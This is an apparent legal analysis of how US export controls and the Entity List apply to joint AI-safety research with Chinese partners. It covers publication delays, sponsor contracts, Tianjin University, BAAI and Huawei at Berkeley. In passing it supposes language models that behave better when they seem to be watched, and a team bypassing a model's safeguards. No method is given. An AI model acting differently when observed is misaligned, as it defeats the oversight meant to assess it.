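### Waiting for a fix

Security researchers often delay publication so that a developer can repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the company did this after its researchers found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that DNA synthesis companies' screening systems failed to catch. The project began in late 2023, and Microsoft worked confidentially with outside partners for ten months to develop tests and improve the screening.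 It published the work in *Science* on October 2, 2025, after companies had widely adopted the improvements.

Researchers who choose to delay publication do not lose the exclusion, because the Bureau of Industry and Security mainly considers whether they are free to publish. A joint team that finds a way around a model's safeguards can therefore tell the developer, wait 90 days before publishing, and keep working with its Chinese members during that time, as long as it plans to publish the method and is free to do so sooner.

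Whether the exclusion applies is less certain if the developer asks the team to promise silence until a fix is ready. Under the first note to paragraph (b), results that researchers have agreed to restrictions on publishing do not count as intended to be published until those restrictions end. Paragraph (b)(1) allows a temporary delay for patent review but does not mention security fixes, which suggests that the promise would suspend the exclusion. The counterargument is that a promise with a fixed end date affects only when the team publishes, and BIS decided that delay alone should not matter. That argument is reasonable for a short, fixed period. It is much weaker if the developer decides when the silence ends, because the developer could prevent publication altogether by never declaring the flaw fixed.

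The team can avoid the question by telling the developer in advance when it will publish, without promising anything. If the flaw cannot be fixed and the team decides to withhold the method, the second note to paragraph (a) applies from then on.

### Sharing with a trusted few

Researchers can share dangerous material only with people they have vetted, instead of publishing it or keeping it secret. Microsoft did this with the sensitive data and code from its protein project. Researchers who want access apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Microsoft recommends this arrangement as a model for other fields. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter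 and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiered access to the tools themselves.

Section 734.7 does not cover material shared on these terms, because the recipients may not pass it on freely. A team that intends to publish an attack is clearly permitted to show it to five fellow researchers in Beijing a month beforehand. If the team plans to show it only to those five, the sharing is very hard to fit within either exclusion, because the team has decided to keep the material restricted.

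The regulation does not settle the status of material that researchers restrict for now but expect to release, such as the Microsoft data, which IBBIS may open up when the risk subsides. The authors might argue that they are still free to publish, since only the recipients signed anything. But the second note covers a decision to restrict as well as an agreement to do so, and "when the risk subsides" is a vague plan for publication. It is safer to treat the material as subject to the EAR until it is released. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* warns staff that signing a non-disclosure agreement related to research makes the research export-controlled. That is broader than section 734.8, under which a promise to keep one file confidential does not disqualify a whole project.

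Besides the 122 questions, the WMDP project has a restricted collection of biology papers used to test unlearning. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that worked on the benchmark, asks anyone who wants the collection to name their collaborators and affiliations and to agree not to distribute it further. Export law should matter less here, because the collection consists of research papers. Those already open to the public stay outside the EAR, even if SecureBio has good reason not to hand out a convenient bundle of them. At most, the selection of papers might count as new information.

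Restricted sharing has already caused export control problems in a dispute over bird flu. In 2011 a US government advisory board recommended that two research groups, one in Wisconsin and one in the Netherlands, publish only limited accounts of how they had made the virus more contagious and share the full details only with selected scientists. Both groups reluctantly agreed. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), an NPR report, says that with publication on hold, American and Dutch export controls began to apply, and the foreign experts at the board's next meeting could read the revised papers only under special licenses. They received paper copies and had to give them back.

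Officials then told the board that legal and security obstacles made it impossible to share the details with only some people. The board had to choose between full publication and none, which NPR reported was one big reason it changed its mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* gives a fuller list of reasons, including revised manuscripts and a classified briefing, and notes that the board never ranked them. The board approved the Wisconsin paper unanimously and the Dutch one by 12 votes to 6. Although BIS has since rewritten section 734.8, an American may still post a dangerous result publicly without a license under the EAR but may need one to send it privately to a single careful colleague in China.

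### Voluntary review by the US government

A team that is unsure whether to publish can ask a federal agency to read the draft. Under the second note to paragraph (b), research voluntarily submitted for US government review counts as intended for publication "when the research is released" in line with that review and any resulting controls. BIS took this wording from a State Department proposal because commenters found it clearer than BIS's own.

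If the agency has no objection, the team publishes and the exclusion covers the result. If the agency asks the team to remove two paragraphs and the team agrees, the exclusion still covers the rest of the paper. But the team has now chosen to restrict those two paragraphs, so sending them to the Chinese co-author may require a license.

The note leaves some doubt about whether the research qualifies while the agency is reviewing it. "When" may mean that the research qualifies only from the moment of release, in which case the American should stop sending the reviewed passages to Beijing until the agency replies. It may also mean "if". Paragraph (b) supports the second reading when the agency can only advise, because the researchers are still free to publish during the review. A cautious team would still pause sharing only the passages under review.

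A team might also publish against the agency's advice. It could not then rely on the note, since the release would not be consistent with the review. It could still argue that advice it was free to reject never restricted publication, and section 734.7 also applies once the paper is public. The bird flu journals were similarly free to reject the board's recommendations, and they delayed publication voluntarily. The note does not apply if a government funder requires the review as a condition of funding, and separate rules govern that case.

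## Listed institutions: Tianjin University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

Wrongly relying on the exclusion is much riskier when a team's Chinese partner is on the Entity List. Sharing even a trivial EAR99 script with that partner may require a license, which BIS would probably refuse.

### What a listing does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the Entity List in February 1997 to name organizations that might divert goods to weapons programs. It can now list any foreign organization whose activities run contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The Commerce Department chairs the committee that decides on listings, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy Departments. A listing doesn't mean the organization broke American export law. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) state that the conduct behind a listing need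 not have involved anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Each Entity List entry states which items need a license and how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will judge an application. Many entries cover everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including EAR99 items, which are not on the control list. Others cover only items on the control list, or some of them, so an American could still send EAR99 code to those organizations without a license. The most common review policy is a presumption of denial, which means BIS will refuse an application unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. License exceptions are almost never available under section 744.16 of the EAR.

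The license requirement applies when a listed organization is the purchaser, intermediary, recipient or end user in a transaction. An exporter therefore needs a license to send a server to an unlisted university that will pass it on to a listed one. Giving a listed organization a US-made machine that is already in China also requires a license, because the EAR cover transfers within a foreign country.

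All of these requirements apply only to items subject to the EAR. Results of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR, so the Entity List requirements don't apply to them. BIS confirms this in its answer to a question about joint research with listed universities. If the collaboration "remains limited to fundamental research", the requirements don't apply to software and technology arising from it. The answer concerns companies, but section 734.8 no longer distinguishes between companies and universities.

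In the same answer, BIS says that research is not fundamental when a researcher restricts publication of its outcome "or restricts the publication of the methods". Read literally, this means that a team that withholds one technique would lose the exclusion for all of its research. Section 734.8 is less strict, since results qualify "to the extent" that the researchers are free to publish them. The regulation should prevail over an informal answer, but a team with a listed partner has more to lose if it doesn't. Such a team would be prudent to publish its methods in full or to keep any unpublished technique on the American side.

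A listing does not forbid contact. BIS says that American companies may deal with a listed organization, but it treats any such dealing as a "red flag", a reason to check more carefully. Americans may also receive goods, data and models from a listed organization, because BIS has no authority over imports. But returning a borrowed instrument is an export and may need a license.

A department or laboratory of a listed university is part of the university and has the same status. A company that the university has set up as a separate legal entity does not have that status, at least for now. On September 30, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule extending the restrictions to any entity at least half owned by listed organizations, but it suspended the rule that November (BIS, 2025). The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but *Extension of the Suspension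 of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended it through January 10, 2027. A team working with a listed university's spin-off company should therefore find out who owns the company before that date. Even during the suspension, the company may not act as a front for the university.

### Which Chinese universities BIS has listed

The main Chinese universities on the Entity List include most of the country's leading engineering schools with defense ties.

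| University | Year BIS added it |
|---|---|
| Beihang University | 2001 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2001 |
| Sichuan University | 2012 |
| University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | 2012 |
| National University of Defense Technology | 2015 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 2020 |
| Harbin Engineering University | 2020 |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | 2020 |
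| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | 2020 |
| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | 2020 |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | 2020 |
| Tianjin University | 2020 |
| University of Science and Technology of China | 2024 |

BIS also lists individual institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organization with more than a hundred institutes, so a co-author's exact institute matters. Beihang is also known as Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and the same restrictions apply under every alias in an entry. BIS warns that the copy on its *Entity List* page is unofficial and may lack recent changes, so the version to check is the one in the Code of Federal Regulations.

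Chinese researchers with American ties publish with these universities. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by the majority staff of two House committees, counted 107 papers that the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute published with Harbin Institute of Technology and 81 with Beihang. The institute is a joint venture between the University of California, Berkeley and Tsinghua University. The counts do not show how many of those papers had an author working in the United States, or how many came out before the partner university was listed.

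### Georgia Tech and Tianjin University

The best-documented American partnership with a listed Chinese university concerned electronics and teaching, but it raised the same legal questions as joint work on AI safety. The Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) had worked with Tianjin University since at least 2013. In December 2016 the two universities and the city of Shenzhen agreed to set up the Georgia Tech Shenzhen Institute, which taught master's students. Separately, the Georgia Tech physicist Walter de Heer helped a former postdoctoral researcher set up a laboratory at Tianjin University to work on graphene, a form of carbon that might one day replace silicon in some chips.

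BIS listed Tianjin University in December 2020 for trade secret theft and research collaboration to advance China's military, according to Reuters' *Georgia Tech to end China partnerships following concerns over military ties*. American prosecutors had charged professors there in 2015 with stealing trade secrets from US companies.

Within a month, Georgia Tech had written *Guidelines for Permissible & Prohibited Activities with Tianjin University* (2021), which let its staff share public information and material from catalog courses, attend the institute's management meetings and pose for photographs. Staff could not export anything to Tianjin University or its employees, or give them gifts, including lapel pins and pencils. Everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, so if a university's entry covers all such items, mailing it even a pencil requires a license.

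The guidelines did not mention fundamental research, possibly because they dealt mainly with the Shenzhen institute, where Georgia Tech said it did no research. Anyone who read them as a complete list would have concluded that they could not send an unpublished draft to a Tianjin colleague, a ban that section 734.8 does not require. But the guidelines also called for a case-by-case review of every activity, so a researcher who asked might have received a different answer.

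The graphene work continued, and in January 2024 Georgia Tech announced the first functional semiconductor made from graphene. In their *Nature* paper, the researchers wrote that they had done most of the work at the Tianjin laboratory, and they thanked a Georgia Tech research institute that receives Defense Department money.

In May 2024, two House committee chairs and the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote to Georgia Tech's president (House Committee on Education and the Workforce, 2024). They described Tianjin University as deeply involved in Chinese defense research and said the graphene work had taken place in a joint laboratory with Bright Stone, a Chinese company with a subsidiary that supplied the Chinese military. On export law, they said only that the closeness of the collaboration "raises questions about Georgia Tech's compliance with the Entity List".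 They did not identify any shipment or disclosure that had needed a license.

Georgia Tech replied that it followed all national security rules and would cooperate. De Heer defended the collaboration by saying that its results were public. Mui (2024), in *Is there a future for U.S.-China research collaboration?*, reported that any device using the material was more than a decade away, and that de Heer and other experts thought it was too early to discuss practical uses. Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-America Studies told Mui that the lawmakers seemed more concerned with the field of research than with Georgia Tech's conduct.

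On September 6, 2024, Georgia Tech announced that it would leave the Shenzhen institute but let the roughly 300 students already admitted finish their degrees. After the listing, it had already dropped a planned doctoral program and capped enrollment at a tenth of the original target. It said the partnership was "no longer tenable" because Tianjin University was still on the Entity List. Its provost, Steven McLaughlin, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Georgia Tech cuts ties with Chinese university under federal scrutiny*, 2024) that withdrawal had become inevitable and that an internal review had found "no evidence whatsoever" of a threat to national security. The review is not strong evidence, because the university was investigating itself.

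In *Moolenaar on Georgia Tech's Decision to Cut Ties with Tianjin University* (2024), John Moolenaar, then chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the withdrawal and hoped that other universities would follow. Virginia Foxx, then chair of the education committee, complained that it should not have taken a congressional investigation to bring the withdrawal about.

The committees made their fullest argument later that month in *CCP on the Quad*. *CCP on the Quad* mainly argues that a published paper captures only part of what researchers learn, and that the rest is practical skill, which partners pick up by working together and can later apply to weapons. The staff also argued that joint research gives a listed university prestige and helps it develop the technology that the listing is meant to keep from it. They accepted, however, that American researchers may work with Tianjin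 University "through an exception for fundamental research", and asked Congress to restrict such work when the federal government pays for it.

This is a serious argument against the exclusion, but not evidence that Georgia Tech misused it. The know-how that worried the committees arises during research, so section 734.8 largely covers it. The *Nature* paper shows that the main result was publishable. It cannot show whether anyone in Atlanta sent Tianjin graphene wafers or equipment, which the exclusion never covers, or whether Bright Stone had a right to keep some results confidential. Either could have led to a violation, but the letter and the committees' account of the graphene project don't establish that either happened.

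There appears to have been no later finding that Georgia Tech broke the EAR. But the committees did find that it had failed to comply with the federal law on foreign gifts to universities, which required it to report a $17 million contract with the Shenzhen institute to the Education Department. Georgia Tech did not report the contract until January 2024, about eight years after it began, and called the omission unintentional.

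Georgia Tech still faced scrutiny after leaving. In May 2026 the Senate HELP Committee (2026) published a letter in which four Republican committee chairs and senators asked the university about money from institutions on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list. They also asked whether each partner was on the Entity List when the relationship began, and what the university did if BIS added the partner later.

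For an AI safety group, the case shows that export law can allow joint publishing without protecting the rest of a partnership. Georgia Tech could probably have kept publishing with Tianjin University indefinitely, but it gave up a teaching program because the listing made the partnership a political liability and any practical support, even a box of office supplies, legally risky.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

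The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a nonprofit research institute that opened in 2018 with support from the Beijing city government and China's science ministry. It releases language models, text-search models and test sets that researchers elsewhere can download. It has also been one of the main Chinese hosts of discussions about the dangers of AI.

At its annual conference in June 2023, BAAI held a forum on AI safety and alignment, with speakers from American laboratories and universities. In March 2024 it helped host a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. Participants including Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua signed a statement proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy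 or improve itself without human approval.

In March 2025, BIS put BAAI on the Entity List. It was one of about 80 additions, most of them Chinese, and BIS grouped it with companies that make servers and supercomputers. BIS cited the development of large AI models and advanced computing with links to the Chinese military. BAAI said it was shocked, that the decision had no basis in fact, and that the Commerce Department should withdraw it. BIS seldom publishes the evidence behind a listing, and its public explanation for this one was short, so outsiders cannot easily judge the dispute.

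A listed organization can ask the same interagency committee to remove it from the list. BIS reviews the request first, which can add time, and the committee has 30 days to decide once it receives the request. The restrictions stay in force until BIS publishes the removal in the *Federal Register*.

These restrictions mostly don't cover a safety dialogue like the one in Beijing, because the scientists there mostly discuss policy, published work or findings they intend to publish. An American may travel to a BAAI conference, give a talk on research she will publish and sign a joint statement. BAAI's conference continued after the listing, and Bengio spoke there again in June 2025. The restrictions would matter if an American company demonstrated an unreleased testing tool to BAAI staff at such an event and explained how it worked.

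BAAI's public models present little difficulty for American researchers, since downloading them is an import, but sending something back requires more care. An American who finds an error in BAAI's code can post the correction in a public repository, where section 734.7 covers it. If she emails it privately, she needs to know that it came from research she is free to publish, or that it contains no technology or software subject to the EAR. The risk of enforcement over a two-line fix is surely negligible, but posting it publicly is just as easy.

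### Researchers with two employers

Prominent Chinese AI researchers often hold posts at both an institute and a university. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman when it was listed, was also a professor at Peking University, which was not on the Entity List. An American who writes papers with such a professor needs to know which employer determines whether the Entity List restrictions apply.

BIS guidance on hiring comes close to answering whether the restrictions cover someone who works for both a listed and an unlisted institution. For a company that wants to employ somebody who will keep working at a listed university, BIS says that employees of listed organizations "are subject to the licensing requirements and policies specific to their employer", as are officers and trustees. A second, unlisted job does not remove the restriction. By that reasoning, a professor with a chair at Peking University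 and a salary from BAAI counts as a BAAI employee whenever an American wants to send her something subject to the EAR.

The wording of section 744.16 gives some support to the argument that the regulation restricts only transactions in which the listed organization is a party. If an American sends a licensed program to Peking University for use in a course there, BAAI is neither the recipient nor the end user, even if one of the course's teachers also works at BAAI. But the argument is weak when that professor receives the material herself, even at her Peking University email address. She still knows what she has read when she works for BAAI, and BIS's answer makes no exception based on the role in which an employee acts.

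Her second job does not put Peking University on the list, so an American may send EAR99 software to her colleagues in the department without a license, unless the American knows that the software will go on to BAAI.

Many affiliations are looser than employment. A professor may advise an institute without pay, hold a fellowship from it or use its computers. The BIS answers do not cover these arrangements, but the agency's treatment of students suggests how it might approach them. BIS says that a listed university's restrictions do not apply to its students, because they do not owe it the kind of duty that an employee or officer does. An unpaid adviser with no responsibilities looks more like a student, while a "chief scientist" who directs an institute's research looks more like an officer, even if the contract gives the post a different title.

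This can mean that a laboratory has to treat two visitors from the same university differently. Suppose a doctoral student and a lecturer from Tianjin University, both Chinese citizens, visit a group in Atlanta that uses an unpublished EAR99 tool. The group can normally show the student the tool's source code, after checking that he isn't collecting it for the university. Showing the lecturer the same code may be a deemed export that needs a license. If the student also has a paid research job at Tianjin, he is probably also an employee, and the group should treat him like the lecturer.

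BIS doesn't prohibit selling or lending an ordinary computer to a listed university's employee who is visiting the United States. Taking the computer back to China would be an export, and an American who hands it over knowing that the visitor plans to do so without a license may also commit a violation.

A US citizen who directs a laboratory at a listed university is not a foreign person, so colleagues in the United States can show him controlled technology without making a deemed export. If he then uses it with his staff in China, he has exported it to a listed organization. Under Georgia Tech's partnership with Tianjin University, a Georgia Tech professor held this kind of position as director of the Tianjin laboratory.

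None of this affects the results of joint research that both sides are free to publish. A BAAI affiliation on a paper therefore doesn't by itself mean that the team needs a license. Still, the team should ask all co-authors about their paid positions at the start and check the affiliations on their recent papers, because a university web page may not list a second employer.

### One project with a listed partner

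Suppose an American university and a listed Chinese university want to test whether language models behave better when they seem to be being watched. No one can block publication. The Chinese university's Entity List entry requires a license for everything subject to the EAR, and license applications face a presumption of denial. The Americans want to share a draft paper, the code they are writing, a commercial software toolkit, a workstation and some private technical advice.

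Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List* advises lab staff to ask, for each transaction or activity, whether anything subject to the EAR will reach the listed organization. This works better than approving or rejecting a partnership as a whole, because the answer can differ even between two emails within the same partnership.

The Americans may send the draft paper and the unfinished code, just as they could to an unlisted partner. But if the American university decides to sell the code, it needs a license to send the next version to a listed partner, even if the code is EAR99. The team can reduce this risk by working in a public repository from the first day. Each version is then published as soon as it is posted, and no one has to prove later what the researchers intended.

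The toolkit is different because it is an input to the research, and its developer does not intend to publish it. Suppose it lets a researcher inspect a model's internal activity, and the American university uses it under a contract that forbids redistribution. Sending a copy to the partner needs a license, which BIS will probably refuse. The university would still need that license even if the developer gave it permission to share the toolkit.

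The Americans can instead run the toolkit themselves and send their partner the measurements, which are results of the research. They should check the output folder for other files before sending it. A table of scores is fine, but a configuration file or error log might reveal how the toolkit works, and that information belongs to the developer. If the partner needs to repeat the measurements, it is best to use a publicly available toolkit from the start.

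The workstation also needs a license, although it is an ordinary desktop computer that anyone could buy. Section 734.8 does not cover goods, and the license is required even if the machine is a gift. Buying it in China may not avoid the requirement, because a US-made computer remains subject to the EAR there and delivering it to the partner is a transfer within the country.

The University of Massachusetts Lowell violated a rule of this kind by sending a device for studying the upper atmosphere, along with antennas and cables, to Pakistan's space agency, which was on the Entity List. The equipment was EAR99 and worth about $205,000, and much of it could have gone to an unlisted Pakistani university without a license. The shipment's scientific purpose did not excuse the violation. In 2013 Lowell agreed to a $100,000 civil penalty, which BIS suspended for two years and promised to waive if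 there were no further violations. The suspension suggests that BIS did not consider the case especially serious.

Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) reports that universities' voluntary disclosures to BIS have included possible Entity List violations. Nine disclosures involved possible deemed export violations, most often with technology in fields such as electronics, telecommunications and aerospace. Universities report these cases themselves, so the figures leave out any violations that go unnoticed.

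Private technical advice is the hardest of the five to classify. An American professor may help the partner's students plan their experiments if she draws only on published work and on joint findings that the team is free to publish. If she also explains a company's confidential training method, she has released private technology to a listed university. The separate limits on helping weapons programs and some military-intelligence users deserve more attention when the partner does defense research.

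Advice based entirely on public information can still be a problem if it concerns a particular machine. The EAR prohibit anyone from servicing an item they know was exported illegally. If the professor learns that the partner's server reached China without the required license, she should not help repair it, even if she only relays instructions from the manufacturer's public manual.

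## Company money: Huawei and the University of California, Berkeley

A company can pay for joint research without taking the results outside section 734.8, because the exclusion doesn't depend on where the money comes from. For this purpose, a grant from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, is the same as one from Google or a charity. But a team can lose the exclusion if the funding contract lets the sponsor decide what the researchers publish.

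Sponsors often want to read a paper before publication. A company may hope to patent something in it, or may want to keep data it shared with the researchers confidential. Paragraph (b) of the text posted by the Bureau of Industry and Security allows a review for either purpose. Under (b)(1), the review must be solely to ensure that publication would not compromise patent rights, and it may delay publication only temporarily. Under (b)(2), the review must be solely to keep the paper from inadvertently revealing proprietary information that the sponsor gave the researchers.

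In its answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts a single review that looks for both patent problems and the sponsor's own secrets, although a strict reading of the word "solely" would rule this out. The regulation provides no basis for a third purpose, such as protecting "the sponsor's business interests".

Owning research results is separate from controlling their publication. A company may hold the patent on an invention, or an exclusive license to use it, while the researchers remain free to describe it in print. A trade secret, however, loses its value once published. A contract checklist from Louisiana Tech University (2019) therefore asks whether the sponsor may claim the resulting information as a trade secret and whether it may approve or disapprove publication. According to the checklist, sponsor review is acceptable, but a right of approval forfeits the exclusion.

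### Four clauses in a research contract

Suppose a company gives an American university $400,000 for a joint study with a university in Beijing on why customer service chatbots invent facts. It also lends the American researchers confidential notes on how it trained its own chatbot. The company's lawyers might propose any of four clauses on publication.

| Clause | Status of the unpublished results |
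|---|---|
| The company may delay a paper by up to 60 days to protect patent rights | Excluded from the start |
| The company may check drafts for confidential data that it supplied | Excluded, but the supplied data are not |
| The company must approve every publication | Subject to the EAR until the company approves them |
| The company must approve every publication during the first year | Subject to the EAR until the company approves them or the year ends |

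The 60-day patent delay fits (b)(1). The regulation sets no maximum number of days, but a delay the company could renew without limit would be hard to call temporary. The Americans can keep sending results to Beijing during the 60 days, because the results still count as intended for publication. The company's patent lawyers may ask them to wait, since disclosing an invention before filing can prevent the company from patenting it in many countries, but any duty to wait would come from the contract rather than the EAR.

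The check for confidential data fits (b)(2), but the training notes are an input to the research and remain subject to the EAR, so the Americans can't treat them as excluded when they write to their partners in Beijing. If the American group includes a Chinese citizen, BIS expects the company, before it hands over the notes, to classify them and discuss with the university who will see them. Notes on training an ordinary chatbot would probably be EAR99, so an unlisted partner could usually receive them without a license, if the company agreed.

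The scope of the second clause also depends on how it defines confidential data. Paragraph (b)(2) covers information that the sponsor "has furnished". If the researchers work out from the chatbot's public replies that the company trained it on an outdated manual, the company did not furnish that finding and may not remove it under this provision. But if a contract defines "confidential information" to include everything the project produces, the sponsor can use its review to block publication of any of the results.

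Sometimes the researchers can't explain a result without the company's data. If the company then removes the result from the paper, the EAR apply to what it removed, according to BIS, and the rest of the research stays excluded.

The third clause gives the company a veto, which disqualifies results even if the company never uses it. Researchers who need someone else's approval are not free to publish, so their results don't count as intended for publication under paragraph (b). They have also accepted a restriction for proprietary reasons, which paragraph (c) rules out.

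It is less clear how much of a project a narrower veto would affect. In its answer on sponsor review, BIS first says that the EAR apply to the information "for which publication is restricted". It then says that university research is not fundamental if the researchers accept other restrictions at an industrial sponsor's request. Under the first statement, a veto over one piece of software would leave the rest of the project excluded from the EAR, but the second could disqualify the whole project. The words "to the extent" in paragraph (b) favor the first.

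A team whose contract lets the sponsor veto publication can still regain the exclusion one result at a time. BIS considered the case of a researcher who had cleared her company's review but hadn't yet published. It concluded that the information was not subject to the EAR if the clearance left her free to publish everything she meant to share and she intended to publish it. The Americans could get written approval to publish one finding, then email that finding to Beijing months before the paper came out. The approval would have to cover everything in the email, including any attached code.

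BIS is stricter than the regulation in one respect. If a sponsor will consider during its review whether to hold the new results as trade secrets, BIS says the research no longer qualifies, "even if your voluntary cooperation would be needed". Researchers may therefore lose the exclusion even when the company can only ask them not to publish. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph (b), since researchers who can refuse a request are free to publish. Perhaps BIS thinks that people who agree in advance to consider such requests don't firmly intend to publish. A university can avoid the dispute by deleting any mention of trade secrets from the review clause.

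The fourth clause depends on the first note to paragraph (b), under which restricted results qualify for the exclusion "once all such restrictions have expired or have been removed". During the first year, the Americans would need to check whether each unapproved result required a license. Once the veto lapses, they may send the same files to Beijing as excluded results, even if the partner is on the Entity List.

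The word "all" matters because the end of the veto changes nothing if a separate confidentiality agreement also covers the results. If the company used its veto in the eighth month to suppress a finding permanently, that finding is still restricted in the thirteenth. The contract should also specify when the year begins, because a year counted from signing ends for all results at once, while a year counted from each draft ends separately for each one.

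The note doesn't make earlier transfers lawful either. If the Americans needed a license to send an unapproved result to a listed partner in the third month and sent it without one, that export would still be unlawful after the veto ended.

The university might argue that a one-year veto, like a promise to wait for a security fix, only postpones publication. But the note would have little purpose if a temporary restriction never disqualified anything.

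### The older answers on industry sponsors

Some university guidance on these clauses is based on Supplement No. 1 to part 734, a set of questions and answers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to print in the EAR. The supplement is no longer in force because BIS removed it in the 2016 rule and moved the content to its website.

Thirty commenters opposed the removal, arguing that the answers would carry less weight on a website and that BIS would be less likely to change its interpretations without formal rulemaking if the answers stayed in the regulations. BIS replied that the answers were illustrative and that none of the thirty had identified a substantive provision missing from the rest of the EAR. The commenters were right that removal made the interpretations less stable, since an agency can revise a web page far more easily than a regulation.

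The answers on industry sponsors have changed little since the 2011 edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's supplement, which had the answer about trade secrets in almost the same words. In that edition, the bureau told a researcher who had cleared a company's review that her information was outside the EAR if she could release it "without restriction or delay". The current answer does not mention delay. The bureau also told a scientist in a corporate laboratory, whose employer reviewed his papers, that he "probably" needed a license to discuss his results with a Vietnamese colleague. The current answer is that he "may" need one.

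Another change helps companies that share proprietary information with universities. Under the 2011 edition, a company whose agreement with a university barred publication had to obtain a license, or qualify for a license exception, before sharing such information with a group that included a Chinese scientist. Under the current answer, the company first determines whether it needs a license. It usually doesn't need one to share EAR99 information with someone who has no ties to a listed organization.

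A university can still cite the supplement to show how long BIS has held a view, but it should base its contracts on section 734.8 and the current answers.

### Huawei's money at Berkeley

Huawei began supporting research at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2011, partly through Futurewei, its American research subsidiary. By early 2019 it had provided about $9 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Major U.S. research universities are cutting ties with Chinese telecom giant Huawei* (2019). That made it one of Berkeley's largest corporate donors, although its gifts were a tiny part of the university's research spending.

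Some of the money went to AI. In October 2016, Huawei (2016) announced $1 million for research at Berkeley on subjects including deep learning, reinforcement learning, language and computer vision. Huawei called it a partnership in basic research, in which its Noah's Ark Laboratory would work closely with the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab.

In the fall of 2018 the FBI gave research chiefs of the University of California a classified briefing on foreign espionage. On January 28, 2019, the Justice Department announced criminal charges against Huawei that included stealing trade secrets and violating sanctions on Iran. Two days later Berkeley stopped accepting new research funding and gifts from Huawei and its subsidiaries and affiliates, Delaney reports in *University of California Berkeley bans new research projects with Huawei*.

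The ban didn't apply to existing multi-year projects, because the university said none of them involved "sensitive technological secrets". Randy Katz, the vice chancellor for research, wrote to campus leaders that Berkeley would honor its existing commitments, VOA reported. The AI partnership therefore continued. Huawei funded it as one of a group of corporate donors that included Intel and Google, and had no exclusive rights to the results.

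Export law did not require Berkeley's decision in January, because Huawei was not yet on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added it effective May 16, 2019, partly because of the conduct alleged in the criminal case, according to the agency's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020). The listing required a license for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial.

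After the listing, the University of California imposed a moratorium that barred all its campuses from accepting new grants, gifts or contracts from Huawei or renewing old ones. Existing projects could continue until they had spent their money, but were to spend it as soon as possible. UC Merced's *Huawei Moratorium* dates the ban to July 2019, and UCLA's *Vice Chancellor for Research Roger Wakimoto Circulates Information about UC Systemwide Restrictions* records that staff there received the rules on August 22.

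While those projects wound down, the university allowed open research to continue but limited contact with Huawei. It told staff and students to stay away from Huawei sites, and told campuses not to invite the company's official representatives to meetings, accept equipment or software from it, or export anything to it. The university also made the exclusion a condition of its own policy by requiring that any exchange of information be "strictly limited to fundamental research intended to be published or already published information". It told campuses to review pending papers with Huawei co-authors, while taking academic freedom into account.

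The university recognized that export controls do not cover the results of fundamental research, but it worried that people at joint meetings might also share technical information from outside that research. Katz later said the line between the two was often "ambiguous" and that Berkeley had cut off both Huawei funding and meetings with Huawei employees out of caution, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford set to review Huawei and Futurewei moratorium in winter* (2019).

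That is a good reason to be careful about meetings, where an engineer's question about a slow program might draw an answer based on another company's confidential code. It is a weaker reason to refuse money for research that everyone involved may publish. The university also refused because of the risk to its reputation.

Institutions reached different decisions on the same facts. Berkeley Lab, the federal laboratory, barred its staff from any current or future activity with listed organizations, even existing open projects. Stanford had stopped new Huawei funding in December 2018, which affected faculty estimated cost them more than $6 million. Joyce Farrell, who led an imaging research center there, argued that professors should not feel guilty about working with Chinese scientists as long as the work was public. Cornell had reported a $3.9 million contract from Huawei's investment arm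 in 2017, and as of March 2019 it had placed no new restrictions on Huawei research.

Berkeley and Stanford also disagreed about Futurewei, which BIS had not listed. Berkeley allowed its faculty to work with Futurewei after checking the company's status with the Commerce Department. By then Futurewei had barred Huawei employees from its offices and moved its own staff to a separate computer system. Stanford concluded that most of the risks of dealing with Huawei also applied to Futurewei. Berkeley's approach was lawful, but a professor would still have needed a license to give Futurewei a private tool knowing that the company would pass it to Huawei.

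### What the sponsor gets back

Receiving money is not an export, because it sends no item out of the country and reveals no technology to anyone. Carrying out research for a sponsor is a service, and the EAR generally do not control services. The Entity List therefore does not require a university to get a license before accepting money from a listed company, but the university must make sure that neither Treasury sanctions nor any other law forbids the payment.

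Berkeley Lab's *Steps and Considerations for Review of Transactions and Activities with Entities* applies the laboratory's usual test to gifts and sponsorship, which is whether anything subject to the EAR will reach the listed organization. If the law allows the laboratory to accept the money, it decides based on risk. It generally declines, and its divisional leaders must approve any exception.

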